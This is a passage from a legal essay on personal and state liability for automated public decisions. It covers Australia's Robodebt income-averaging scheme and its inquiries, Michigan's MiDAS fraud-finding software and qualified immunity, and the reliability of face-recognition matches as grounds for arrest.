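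Carla opens 100 of the 10,000 records, finds no errors and signs all the letters. She has made an honest attempt to find out whether the system works, so a claim that she was indifferent to harm would almost certainly fail. But if 3% of the debts were false, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time, and she would be sending 300 false demands. Relying on such a small sample might be negligent, but it is not dishonest. Her main problem is that the statute requires her to consider every record and she has left 9,900 unopened. If she knows that, a claimant could argue that she knowingly exceeded her power, though her sample would help show that she did not expect to harm anyone.

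Dev's manager tells him that the supplier has validated the system, so he signs without checking. It is also settled that he is not liable for misfeasance as long as he believes the validation makes the letters lawful. It is arguable whether his reliance counts as a real attempt to do his job. He has a better case if he cannot open the records than if he can open them with one click. He should also ask whether the validation covered the legal basis of the debts. If several people then prove that their debts are false and Dev keeps signing, the manager's assurance will protect him less and less.

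### Whether the law rewards ignorance

Asha may be safer from liability than Brian because she never opened a record where she could have seen a warning. Critics can fairly object that rules based on an official's state of mind give officials a reason not to check for warnings and agencies a reason not to display them.

The usual reply is that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. In Mengel, Justice Deane treated "deliberate blindness" to a lack of power and to likely injury as a form of malice. The House of Lords defined wilful blindness narrowly in Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris (2001), an insurance case. The person must suspect specific facts, with good reason, and deliberately avoid confirming them. An official who hides the warning column because he suspects what it contains could meet this test.

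Such cases are hard to prove. In October 2026, the English Court of Appeal overturned a ruling that a solicitor had dishonestly assisted in misappropriating a company's funds (Rose, 2026, *CA overturns ruling that solicitor turned 'blind eye' to fraud*).

The reply also becomes weaker as software improves. If one debt in 100 is false and the false ones look like the rest, Asha has no reason to suspect any particular letter. She knows that the system makes mistakes, but that is not a suspicion about specific facts. The manager who approves all 10,000 letters, however, can expect about 100 of them to be wrong. Three Rivers allows a claim if the official knew that the act would probably injure the claimant or a class to which the claimant belonged. It is uncertain whether all the recipients would form such a class when 99% of them owe the money.

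A duty to look is more effective against this kind of ignorance. Asha may not know what a record says, but she almost certainly knows that she never opened it. If she knows the statute requires her to consider the record, she must also know that she is breaking the law by not opening it. The Medical Republic suggests that the Queensland ruling could help people whose disability payments have been cut. Under Mid Density, an official who makes no attempt to consult the records similarly loses immunity, whatever she believed. The objective test in American law avoids part of the problem.

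Mengel illustrates a good reason not to extend personal liability much further. The inspectors honestly misunderstood their powers, and a rule based on what they should have known would have made them personally liable for a family's business losses. An official's employer can often pay instead. Justice Beach thought the Australian government could easily have been held liable for its officials' misfeasance over Robodebt if the claimants could prove the tort against the officials themselves.

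That proof is difficult when one team knows the error rate, another knows the law and a third signs the letters. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Victoria accepted "systems intentionality" as a way to prove misfeasance against a public body, according to the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026). This approach treats an organisation's systems and practices as evidence of its state of mind. A claimant could then point to a process that sends debt letters and gives nobody time to open the records, without having to find one official who knew everything.

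## Robodebt: what officials were told and what they failed to ask

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and involved two Australian government departments. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed and operated the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, and its lawyers had warned before the scheme started that the calculation might be unlawful.

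### How income averaging created false debts

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed only what employers had paid over a longer period, usually a year. Software at Human Services divided the annual figure by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight and compared it with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her income for the year is $13,000, so averaging gives:

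$13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 per fortnight

The software now attributes $500 of undeclared income to every fortnight she was on benefits, or $6,500 in total. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule), she appears to have been overpaid by $200 each fortnight. Human Services bills her for 13 × $200 = $2,600, and she owes none of it. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but this does not reduce the debt because she was not claiming benefits then.

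The tax record and the arithmetic in this example are both accurate. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year often have casual or irregular work. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia said this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior public servants in charge.

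When the two figures differed, Human Services asked the person to explain the difference. If she could not, it treated the averaged figure as her real income and demanded repayment. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have needed payslips from a casual job she had left more than five years before. Human Services took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors.

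Before Robodebt, a compliance officer usually contacted the recipient and looked for other evidence of their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officers had long used averaging as a last resort when they could not find enough evidence. Under Robodebt, the software averaged the income of anyone who did not respond, and no officer looked for other evidence first. The savings depended on leaving out that search. Staff could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, while the new plan was for about 867,000 over three years, roughly ten times as many each year.

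The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia. It claimed an average of about $4,100 per person and recovered an average of about $2,000 from each person who paid.

### The warnings from 2014 to 2019

In late 2014, Human Services described its idea of averaging income to Social Services. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that the legislation required officials to consider actual fortnightly earnings, and were concerned that averaging might not comply. Policy staff gave similar advice and added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong.

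On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The department wrote that, according to Social Services, the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and legislation.

A week later, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He had a colleague change the wording to match, but the substance of the plan stayed the same. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet did not mention averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach would not change how officials assessed income. The Cabinet committee that reviews spending approved the proposal on 25 March.

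By then the two officials knew that the plan still used averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that they had come to accept Human Services' view that this was no different in principle from the earlier use of averaging as a last resort. But compliance staff at Human Services had not properly involved their department's lawyers, and nobody had obtained independent legal advice.

After the scheme began, some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many decisions. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the government five times. The New Daily (2024) reports that he told a later inquiry he then lost his position. A ruling could cancel one person's debt, but Human Services kept using averaging on everyone else.

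By the end of 2016, critics were saying publicly that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman started an investigation. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a misleading account of its 2014 advice. The Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and Human Services resumed it.

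Human Services had also hired the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme's operation. PwC finished its final report but never delivered it, and Human Services still paid the last invoice of about $470,000. Neither organisation has a written record of the reason. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a deputy secretary at Human Services had probably told PwC that the report was not required, because she worried it would become public. The minister had already seen a presentation that was just as critical.

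In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. Recipients filed a class action on 19 November. The government announced the same month, nearly five years after its own lawyers first raised the problem, that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

### Whether the minister should have asked why the advice had changed

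After a change of government, the Robodebt Royal Commission, a public inquiry that could compel people to give evidence, investigated the scheme. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations and judged Morrison by his responsibilities as a minister. Under the Cabinet Handbook, ministers were expected to take full responsibility for the accuracy of advice given to Cabinet under their names, and to provide enough detail about risks for an informed decision.

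In February, Morrison read that averaging was central to the plan and that it would need new legislation. In March he took a proposal to Cabinet that said no new legislation was needed and did not explain the change. The Royal Commission held that he was "not entitled without further question to rely" on this contradictory content. It thought that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, would have said, if asked, that Human Services had given up averaging. The Commission also found that Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging, so her answer would have exposed the problem.

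The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had to decide whether they engaged in corrupt conduct. The statutory definition includes breaches of public trust and conduct that could adversely affect the honest or impartial performance of a public official's duties. Following a High Court decision on a similar law, the Anti-Corruption Commission read "adversely affects" as referring to honesty and integrity, not merely to how well officials do their jobs. On this reading, an incompetent decision is not corrupt, however much harm it does. The Anti-Corruption Commission applied the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, and a rule from Briginshaw v Briginshaw (1938) that courts should not lightly find serious allegations proved.

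The Royal Commission had also raised the possibility that Morrison "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry", which would be close to wilful blindness. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that none of the evidence came near to establishing that he had done so, and in March 2026 it concluded that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The different legal tests explain only part of the disagreement. A minister can fail in his responsibility to Cabinet without being dishonest, so both bodies could have been right. But Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, who led the anti-corruption investigation, also rejected the view that Morrison should have realised the proposal was misleading. She reasoned that departments often disagreed early on and settled their differences later, and that ministers treated the final proposal as a guarantee from department heads that this had happened. Morrison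 was not a lawyer, and other departments had reviewed the plan without objecting.

He was also very busy. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. The Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. Kilgour accepted his evidence that he had not regarded the two documents as inconsistent.

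She also differed on what would have happened if Morrison had asked. She thought the question would probably have gone from the head of Social Services to Wilson, and from Wilson to one of the two officials who had changed their minds. Morrison would then have heard that the department now better understood how the scheme complied with the law, and he could hardly have been at fault for accepting that.

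This is plausible, but it depends on Wilson consulting her colleague. Kilgour found that Wilson continued to believe for some time that the scheme did not involve averaging. If she had answered from her own knowledge, she would have given Morrison the answer the Royal Commission predicted. Even if that answer would have falsely reassured him, he may still have had reason to ask.

The exact question a minister asks also matters. Officials can easily answer "Are you now satisfied that this is legal?" with a yes. A question about what had changed would have been harder to deflect, because the law was the same and the software would still average people's incomes. Only the officials' opinion had changed, and Morrison could have asked to see the legal advice behind the change.

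In his *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Morrison argued that government would become unworkable if ministers had to relitigate the details of every submission. That is a good argument against a duty to recheck all advice, but a duty to ask why advice has changed is much narrower. It applies only when an official has been told that something is a problem and is then told, without explanation, that it is not. In this case, the committee gave its approval less than five weeks after Morrison signed the minute.

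A busy minister may still fail to notice a change in advice, as Morrison said he did. Cabinet could reduce that risk by requiring departments to list any earlier contrary advice in the proposal and explain why they no longer follow it. Officials who gave the original advice have less excuse for missing the change, since they know what they said and why. The Anti-Corruption Commission blamed the departments, particularly Social Services, for not telling ministers that the scheme needed legislation.

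Critics worry about the incentives the outcome creates. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, ministers can escape responsibility for their policies by saying nobody told them of a problem. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, replied that ministers must be able to rely in good faith on their departments, especially on technical matters. If Cabinet papers disclosed changes in legal advice, ministers could still rely on their departments, but they would find it harder to say they had not known.

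### The two officials who acted corruptly

The Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both had misled people who were in a position to check the scheme.

Withnell misled the Social Services officials, and through them their department, about averaging. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues may already have persuaded him that the scheme didn't need new legislation. He may have honestly believed the scheme was lawful. He was corrupt because he lied about how it worked, which prevented others from judging its legality.

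Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response to the Ombudsman. In a second response, she gave the impression that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed how it planned to use averaging. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that she knew this was misleading.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face prosecution. Prosecutors cannot legally use what the two officials said in the anti-corruption investigation against them in a criminal trial. Monash Lens explains that anti-corruption commissions can force people to incriminate themselves, and the law gives them this protection in exchange. Without the officials' admissions, the Anti-Corruption Commission saw too little evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Both have retired from the public service.

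The Anti-Corruption Commission found that the other four, including a former head of Human Services and its chief counsel, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, but stressed that such maladministration is often not corruption. Its findings are therefore little evidence of whether officials took reasonable care.

### The class action settlements

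In June 2021, Justice Murphy approved a settlement of $112 million, including legal costs. The government had admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging, and had already refunded $707.9 million of what it had collected. The settlement therefore mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money.

Murphy thought the negligence claims were weak and doubted that the government owed the recipients a duty of care. He said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

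The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class action used these documents to seek an appeal against the settlement, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. The parties agreed to a new settlement after mediation in July 2025.

Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement in June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million is for running the payment scheme and up to $13.5 million is for legal costs. The court also allowed the company that funded the proposed appeal to take $35 million from the compensation.

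People who repaid a debt based on averaging can generally choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving any further loss. Most of those who repaid nothing can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. For the first time, the settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. People receive nothing if Human Services calculated their debts from payslips or other information they sent in reply to its letters, because those debts did not rely on averaging.

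Beach called Robodebt a "fiasco in public administration". The misfeasance claim concerned five senior public servants, and he expected a trial would have been mainly about the legal principles and what those people knew. He thought the case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems were well known, than for 2015. The claim settled without a trial, so no court has decided whether any of the five committed misfeasance, and the size of the settlement is not evidence that they did.

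### The check that would have stopped the scheme

The software worked as its designers intended, so testing it for faults or tracing a debt back to the tax record would not have helped. Payslips or bank statements could have shown that a particular debt was false, but asking staff to look for them in every case would have meant returning to the old manual process, which could handle only about a tenth as many cases. Human Services would then have lost most of the savings that were the reason for the scheme. It could have learned of the errors with less work from the tribunal's rulings. These rejected the method itself, so each ruling had implications for thousands of other debts.

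One legal check before launch would have covered all the debts. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that if somebody had obtained competent independent legal advice before the proposal went to the Cabinet committee, the committee would very likely not have approved it without new legislation, if at all. A written opinion would have cost almost nothing compared with the $1.763 billion in unlawful debts.

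But Social Services already had legal advice in 2014, and it was essentially right. The problem was that officials who supported the scheme could control whether others saw the advice and how they understood it. Kilgour therefore suggested that an independent lawyer give a formal opinion on any such measure and that departments attach the opinion to the proposal. The Royal Commission had made similar recommendations about independent advice, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told Kilgour in February 2026 that the government had implemented them.

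A legal check might not have made the debts accurate, because Parliament could have changed the law to allow averaging. The woman in the example might then have owed $2,600 for income she never earned while on benefits. But to pass that law, the government would have had to explain to Parliament how averaging worked, and anyone who tried the calculation on a person with irregular work would have seen the problem.

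## Qualified immunity and Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using software that averaged people's earnings much as Robodebt would nearly two years later. The software also generated fraud accusations. Some of the accused sued the agency's managers personally, and the outcome depended on qualified immunity.

### The two questions

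Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. When an official claims qualified immunity, the court asks whether the official violated a right and whether the law clearly established that right at the time. The person suing must win on both questions. Since Pearson v. Callahan (2009), judges may take the questions in either order, so they can grant immunity without deciding whether the official violated a right. The next official who does the same thing may then be immune too, because there is still no ruling against it.

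Law is clearly established when earlier decisions have put the question "beyond debate", a phrase from Ashcroft v. al-Kidd (2011). The earlier cases need not have identical facts, and in Hope v. Pelzer (2002) the Supreme Court accepted that officials can have fair warning even in new circumstances. The Court was stricter in March 2026, when it voted six to three to grant immunity to a Vermont police sergeant who had used a wristlock on a protester at a sit-in. The Daily Signal reports that it did so because the lower court had not found a case condemning "similar actions in similar circumstances".

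Before Harlow v. Fitzgerald (1982) made the test objective, officials could also lose immunity because they acted out of malice. Immunity now depends on whether the law was clear, regardless of whether the official acted sincerely or out of spite.

It is less certain whether an official's actual knowledge still counts. Preis (2025), in *Qualified Immunity & Subjective Knowledge*, points out that the Supreme Court calls the test wholly objective but keeps repeating that immunity does not protect "those who knowingly violate the law". Preis thinks knowledge should count, and that claimants could prove it from an agency's policies or training. Under that approach, a manager whose training had covered the right to a hearing might lose immunity even if no court had ruled on a similar system.

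### Relying on a superior, a policy or a lawyer

Even if the law was clear, Harlow lets officials keep their immunity if they prove "extraordinary circumstances" and show that they neither knew nor should have known the legal rule. Officials have since used this exception to argue that they were only doing what they were told. *Qualified Immunity for “Just Following Orders”* (2026), an essay in the Harvard Law Review Forum, finds that courts do not accept orders as a complete defence, but ask whether it was reasonable to rely on them.

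Knowing less can protect an official under qualified immunity, as it can with misfeasance. In Bilida v. McCleod (2000), two officers seized a raccoon from a home because a superior told them to. They knew that police and an animal control officer had recently been there, and that raccoons can carry rabies. The appeals court granted them immunity because there were "no warning signs" that the order was unlawful, and they could assume their superior had either got a warrant or decided they did not need one. In Halley v. Huckaby (2018), an officer who took a child to a safe house without knowing the details of the case had immunity, but another officer who knew the facts and went along with the welfare agency's obviously mistaken conclusion did not.

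A written policy helps most when the law is unsettled. In Wilson v. Layne (1999), US marshals took a reporter and a photographer into a home while carrying out an arrest warrant. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Constitution but granted immunity, partly because the marshals' written policy allowed for it and there was little case law. The Court added that a policy cannot justify a belief that settled case law contradicts. A sheriff lost immunity for much the same reason after he enforced a local ordinance on derelict vehicles that let officials take property without notice or a hearing. He should have known that this was unconstitutional.

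Most courts give less weight to legal advice. In Messerschmidt v. Millender (2012), police asked a superior and a deputy district attorney to approve their application for a search warrant. The residents later challenged the warrant as too broad. The Supreme Court held that these approvals helped show that the officers had acted reasonably, but did not prove it on their own. Three justices objected that superiors and prosecutors may be biased, and that one official's approval should not excuse another's unconstitutional act.

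The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, has warned that if legal advice always gave officials immunity, they could protect themselves by obtaining "self-serving legal memoranda". When an official has relied on a lawyer's advice, the Tenth Circuit considers whether the advice was clear and specific to the case, whether the lawyer had all the facts, how competent the lawyer was and how much time passed before the official acted.

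In all these cases, relying on advice is more reasonable if the advice is plausible and there are no warning signs. But even plausible advice rarely helps an official who breaks a rule that courts have already made clear.

### Which kind of advice AI resembles

None of these cases involved software, so applying them to AI is an analogy and not settled law. The best comparison depends on what the official uses the system for.

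An instruction to use a system resembles a written policy. If the manual tells a caseworker to act on every flag, she can cite it as the marshals cited their policy. The manual supports her belief that the procedure is lawful, but it is not evidence that any particular flag is correct.

A chatbot's answer to a legal question is more like a lawyer's advice, and the Tenth Circuit's factors suit it fairly well. A court could ask whether the official gave the chatbot all the facts, whether the answer addressed them and how often the system gets such questions right. The Sixth Circuit's worry about self-serving memoranda is more serious here, because an official can rephrase the question in seconds until the chatbot gives the desired answer. In Sornberger v. City of Knoxville, officers who had given a prosecutor a one-sided account could not rely on the prosecutor's approval, and an official who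 gives a chatbot a leading prompt should not be able to rely on its answer either.

The comparison between software and a superior is weak. The officers in Bilida could assume that the person giving the order had considered whether it was lawful, but when software flags a benefit claim, it's possible that nobody has considered whether acting on the flag is lawful.

A match or a score is a factual claim, so it is closest to information from a colleague. Courts have separate rules for officers who rely on facts from a colleague, and these rules matter most when police arrest someone because of a match.

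AI advice about the law may seldom change whether an official receives qualified immunity. Suppose a chatbot tells a benefits manager that she can stop welfare payments before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court held in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that recipients are entitled to a hearing first. She should know that rule, so relying on the chatbot will probably not give her immunity. If the law were unsettled, she would be immune with or without the chatbot's advice. Advice matters more when the rule is clear but its application depends on the facts, such as whether police have enough evidence for a search.

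### How Michigan's software found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, ran fraud investigations without staff from October 2013 to August 2015. It opened a case when a former employer disputed a claim or when someone's benefits seemed inconsistent with their earnings. It compared benefits with earnings by spreading each quarter's earnings evenly over 13 weeks, so wages from a job that began in March could count against benefits paid in January.

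Robodebt used this kind of calculation to demand repayment, while MiDAS used it as grounds for suspecting fraud. Fraud depends on what a person intended, and MiDAS judged intent by sending the person a form and applying a logic tree, a fixed set of if-then rules, to the reply.

The form did not contain the word "fraud" or explain what had raised the suspicion. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The result depended on a second question, which asked why the person had felt entitled to benefits:

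| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money, or someone else had filed or certified the claim | Fraud |
| Had not been paid yet, reported net pay, misunderstood the reporting rules, or thought the employer reported earnings | Repayment of benefits, as a mistake |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within ten days | Fraud |

According to the US Department of Labor, most of the fraud findings were against people who had not replied to the agency's forms. Many had little chance to reply, because MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims and the agency sent the forms to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer had a reason to open. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and nobody followed them up. When someone didn't reply, the agency could not tell whether they were innocent and had never seen the form or guilty and had ignored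 it, even though the form looked like a verification step.

The penalty for fraud was four times the benefits, plus interest at 1% a month. The dissenting judge in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023) gives the example of a woman who received $400 in benefits that MiDAS judged fraudulent four years later. She would owe:

$400 in benefits + $1,600 penalty + $1,232 interest = $3,232

She had 30 days to appeal. The notices gave a telephone number for help, but state auditors found that the agency had left more than 90% of calls unanswered. The agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS.

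Michigan's Auditor General reviewed about 22,000 of the automated fraud findings, and 93% of them involved no fraud, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The dissenting judge noted that this figure has since come into question. The claimants argued that at least half of 67,740 findings were wrong, which would mean almost 34,000 false accusations. Neither figure shows how many people owed nothing, since some who committed no fraud may have been overpaid by mistake. But at either error rate, the Hand formula would justify a lot of checking. If half the findings were wrong, a caseworker who spent an hour on each file could have spared one person thousands of dollars in penalties for every two hours of work.

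### Warnings inside the agency

The two managers who remained in the lawsuit longest were Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy group. Geskey testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), it is unclear whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Moffett-Massey said she had been unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS. She had the automatic fraud findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

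The following month, the Department of Labor told her that every finding of fraud required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not conduct one. She replied that staff had spent "countless hours" going through the rules without finding such a limit. In November the department formally reported that the practice violated federal law. Despite his earlier advice, Geskey drafted the agency's response defending the practice.

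The agency's legal department had reviewed the forms before Geskey and the director approved them. But the head of the team that wrote the forms could not recall whether anyone had discussed due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes a person's property. If Geskey's objections reached Moffett-Massey, she would struggle to argue that there were no warning signs. The Department of Labor's warning is weaker evidence against her, because she received it after the automatic findings had stopped. The appeals court did not need to weigh this evidence, because it decided the case on other grounds.

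### Why the appeals court refused immunity in 2019

The managers first asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuit before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage, judges assume that the claimants' allegations are true. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Clay, 2019), the Sixth Circuit's opinion, describes the claimants' allegations that the agency ended people's right to benefits as soon as MiDAS found fraud, and took their wages and tax refunds without giving them a chance to respond. The claimants also alleged that no human took part in the findings.

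On those facts, the Sixth Circuit denied immunity. Goldberg required a hearing before the state cut off welfare payments, and other Supreme Court cases required one before wage garnishment or the dismissal of a public employee for cause. Any reasonable official would have known this. The court rejected the attempt to blame the software, writing that "MiDAS did not create itself," and held that it made no difference that a computer had ended the benefits.

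The claimants' equal protection claim failed because they had not alleged that the managers intentionally singled them out. Their Fourth Amendment claim also failed because the court held that their right against unreasonable seizures was not clearly established in this context.

### Why it granted immunity in 2023

By 2023 the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action and had dismissed the claims against the other agency staff. Four claimants remained, and their claims against Moffett-Massey and Geskey concerned only the questionnaires and notices. The claim that the agency had acted illegally by finding fraud automatically was no longer before the appeals court, because the trial judge had not connected the two managers to it. Claims against two private contractors were still pending.

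By then, the evidence also showed that none of the four had lost ongoing benefits. MiDAS's fraud findings concerned periods that had already ended, and the agency took money or refused new benefits months or years later. Before doing so, it issued notices that identified the employer, the period and the alleged fraud, and gave 30 days to appeal. State law provided several further levels of appeal.

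Goldberg did not cover this situation. The Sixth Circuit found no earlier case that clearly ruled out notices and appeals like these, and it granted both managers immunity. It did not decide whether the process was constitutional.

The judges criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program judge a claimant's intent, or to spread people's income over weeks in which they had not earned it. But they wrote that "technology has nothing to do with it", because they would have reached the same result if staff had carried out every step.

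One judge dissented over when the agency deprived the claimants of their property. The majority reasoned that this happened when the agency took their money or refused them benefits, and that the notices therefore came in time. The dissenting judge thought it happened when the agency declared them guilty and imposed the penalties, because they could have sued immediately. On that view, the only process they received beforehand was a questionnaire that did not mention fraud.

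The process the majority described worked less well in practice. All four claimants missed the 30-day appeal deadline because they had not received the notices or had not understood their significance. Patti Cahoo learned from her credit report that she owed $34,475, while she was preparing to file for bankruptcy. The majority accepted that the argument about returned mail was stronger, since the Supreme Court has required officials to do more when notice of a tax sale comes back undelivered. However, nobody had produced evidence linking the two managers to how the agency delivered its letters, and Section 1983 does not make managers liable for what their subordinates do. The forms, their delivery and the automatic findings were harmful in combination, but the court could hold each manager responsible only for the parts that the evidence tied to them.

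### The state's own liability

Section 1983 does not allow claims for damages against a state, but other people accused of fraud through MiDAS sued the agency under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or the law already provides an adequate remedy. The state can be responsible for what its agents do even when they are not following official policy. Two of the dissenting justices argued that only the legislature may create such a right to damages. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 people could now sue.

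The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned his money. Bauserman was not one of the four claimants in the federal case, but his experience shows that a timely appeal did not always stop the agency from taking money.

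Bauserman and the others did not have to find an earlier case like theirs or prove which manager was to blame. Governmental immunity is not a defence to such claims either, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. In October 2022 the state agreed to settle the class action for $20 million. Eight months later, the Sixth Circuit granted the two managers immunity, so only the state paid for the harm.

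### Whether new technology escapes clearly established law

Critics, including the Constitutional Accountability Center in *Qualified Immunity*, object that claimants often have to find an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Under that approach, officials who use a new kind of software would nearly always be immune, because no court will have ruled on it. The 2026 wristlock decision strengthens this worry. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Supreme Court had turned immunity into an "absolute shield" for police, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer*.

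The 2019 ruling is good evidence that the objection is overstated. The Sixth Circuit described the right as one to a hearing before the state takes someone's benefits, so MiDAS broke an existing rule in a new way. In 2023 the judges wrote that they would rule the same way on the same facts.

The objection is stronger when automation changes the procedure itself. An agency relying on staff could hardly have reopened six years of claims and accused tens of thousands of former claimants, so courts have rarely had to decide what notice such people should receive. The two managers benefited from this lack of precedent, though the judges attributed it to the timing and the appeals rather than the software.

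Courts could reduce the problem by deciding whether an official's conduct was unconstitutional even when they grant immunity. The Sixth Circuit chose not to do so in 2023, so a manager in another state could send the same questionnaire and point to the same lack of precedent. The court also did not decide whether an agency may let software find people guilty of fraud with no human involved. The Department of Labor's position is that it may not. A letter from the department would clearly warn a manager, but because it is not a court decision, it might not be enough to remove her immunity under the current test.

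## Police matches and the need for independent evidence

Police in the United States need probable cause to arrest someone, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Courts have not set a numerical threshold, but probable cause requires more than suspicion and less than the proof needed to convict. An officer whose only evidence is a face match therefore needs some idea of how likely the match is to be correct, and the score the software displays does not measure that likelihood.

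### What a match score means

To identify an unknown suspect, face recognition software converts the face in a "probe image", such as a frame from a security camera, into a list of numbers. It then compares these numbers with those for every photo in a database and ranks the closest candidates by similarity score. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the software returns candidates even if the suspect is not in the database, because some face is always the closest.

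A "93% match" means that two faces score 93 on the supplier's similarity scale, not that there is a 93% chance they belong to the same person. That chance also depends on how many other people in the database would score as high, and on whether the suspect is in it.

Suppose police search 5 million driving licence photos, and two different people score 93 or more once in every 100,000 comparisons (all the numbers here are invented). The number of innocent people who reach that score will be about:

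5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 50

If the suspect is in the database and scores above 93, there are 51 candidates. On average, each has about a 2% chance (1 in 51) of being the right person, even though the software rejected 99.999% of the innocent faces.

With better software, a false match might occur only once in 10 million comparisons, or once in every two searches of this database. If every suspect were in the database, 100 searches would find 100 suspects and 50 innocent people, so a third of the matches would be wrong. If only half the suspects were in the database, half the matches would be wrong. Such a match is a very good lead but still weak grounds for an arrest.

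A different kind of evidence can improve the odds quickly. Suppose the suspect drove away in his own truck, a model that one person in 1,000 owns. Of the 50 innocent candidates in the first example, an average of 0.05 would own that model. A candidate who owns it would therefore be the right person about 95% of the time (1 ÷ 1.05).

### Why a line-up may not be independent

Police often follow up a match by showing a witness a photo line-up that includes the candidate. Although the witness's memory did not come from the software, the software selected the candidate for looking like the suspect, so an innocent candidate will tend to resemble the person the witness remembers more than the others in the line-up do. Phil Mayor, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2023) that this "rigs the system".

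Suppose the witness always recognises the real suspect but also picks an innocent look-alike half the time. If police tested all 51 candidates, the witness would pick the suspect and about 25 innocent people, so being picked would raise a candidate's chance of being the right person from 2% to only about 4%. A rejection would be more informative, especially from a witness who had seen the suspect clearly.

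Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a frame from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photo. The security contractor who picked him from a line-up had watched the video but had not seen the theft, so she was repeating the comparison the software had made.

### Woodruff v. Oliver

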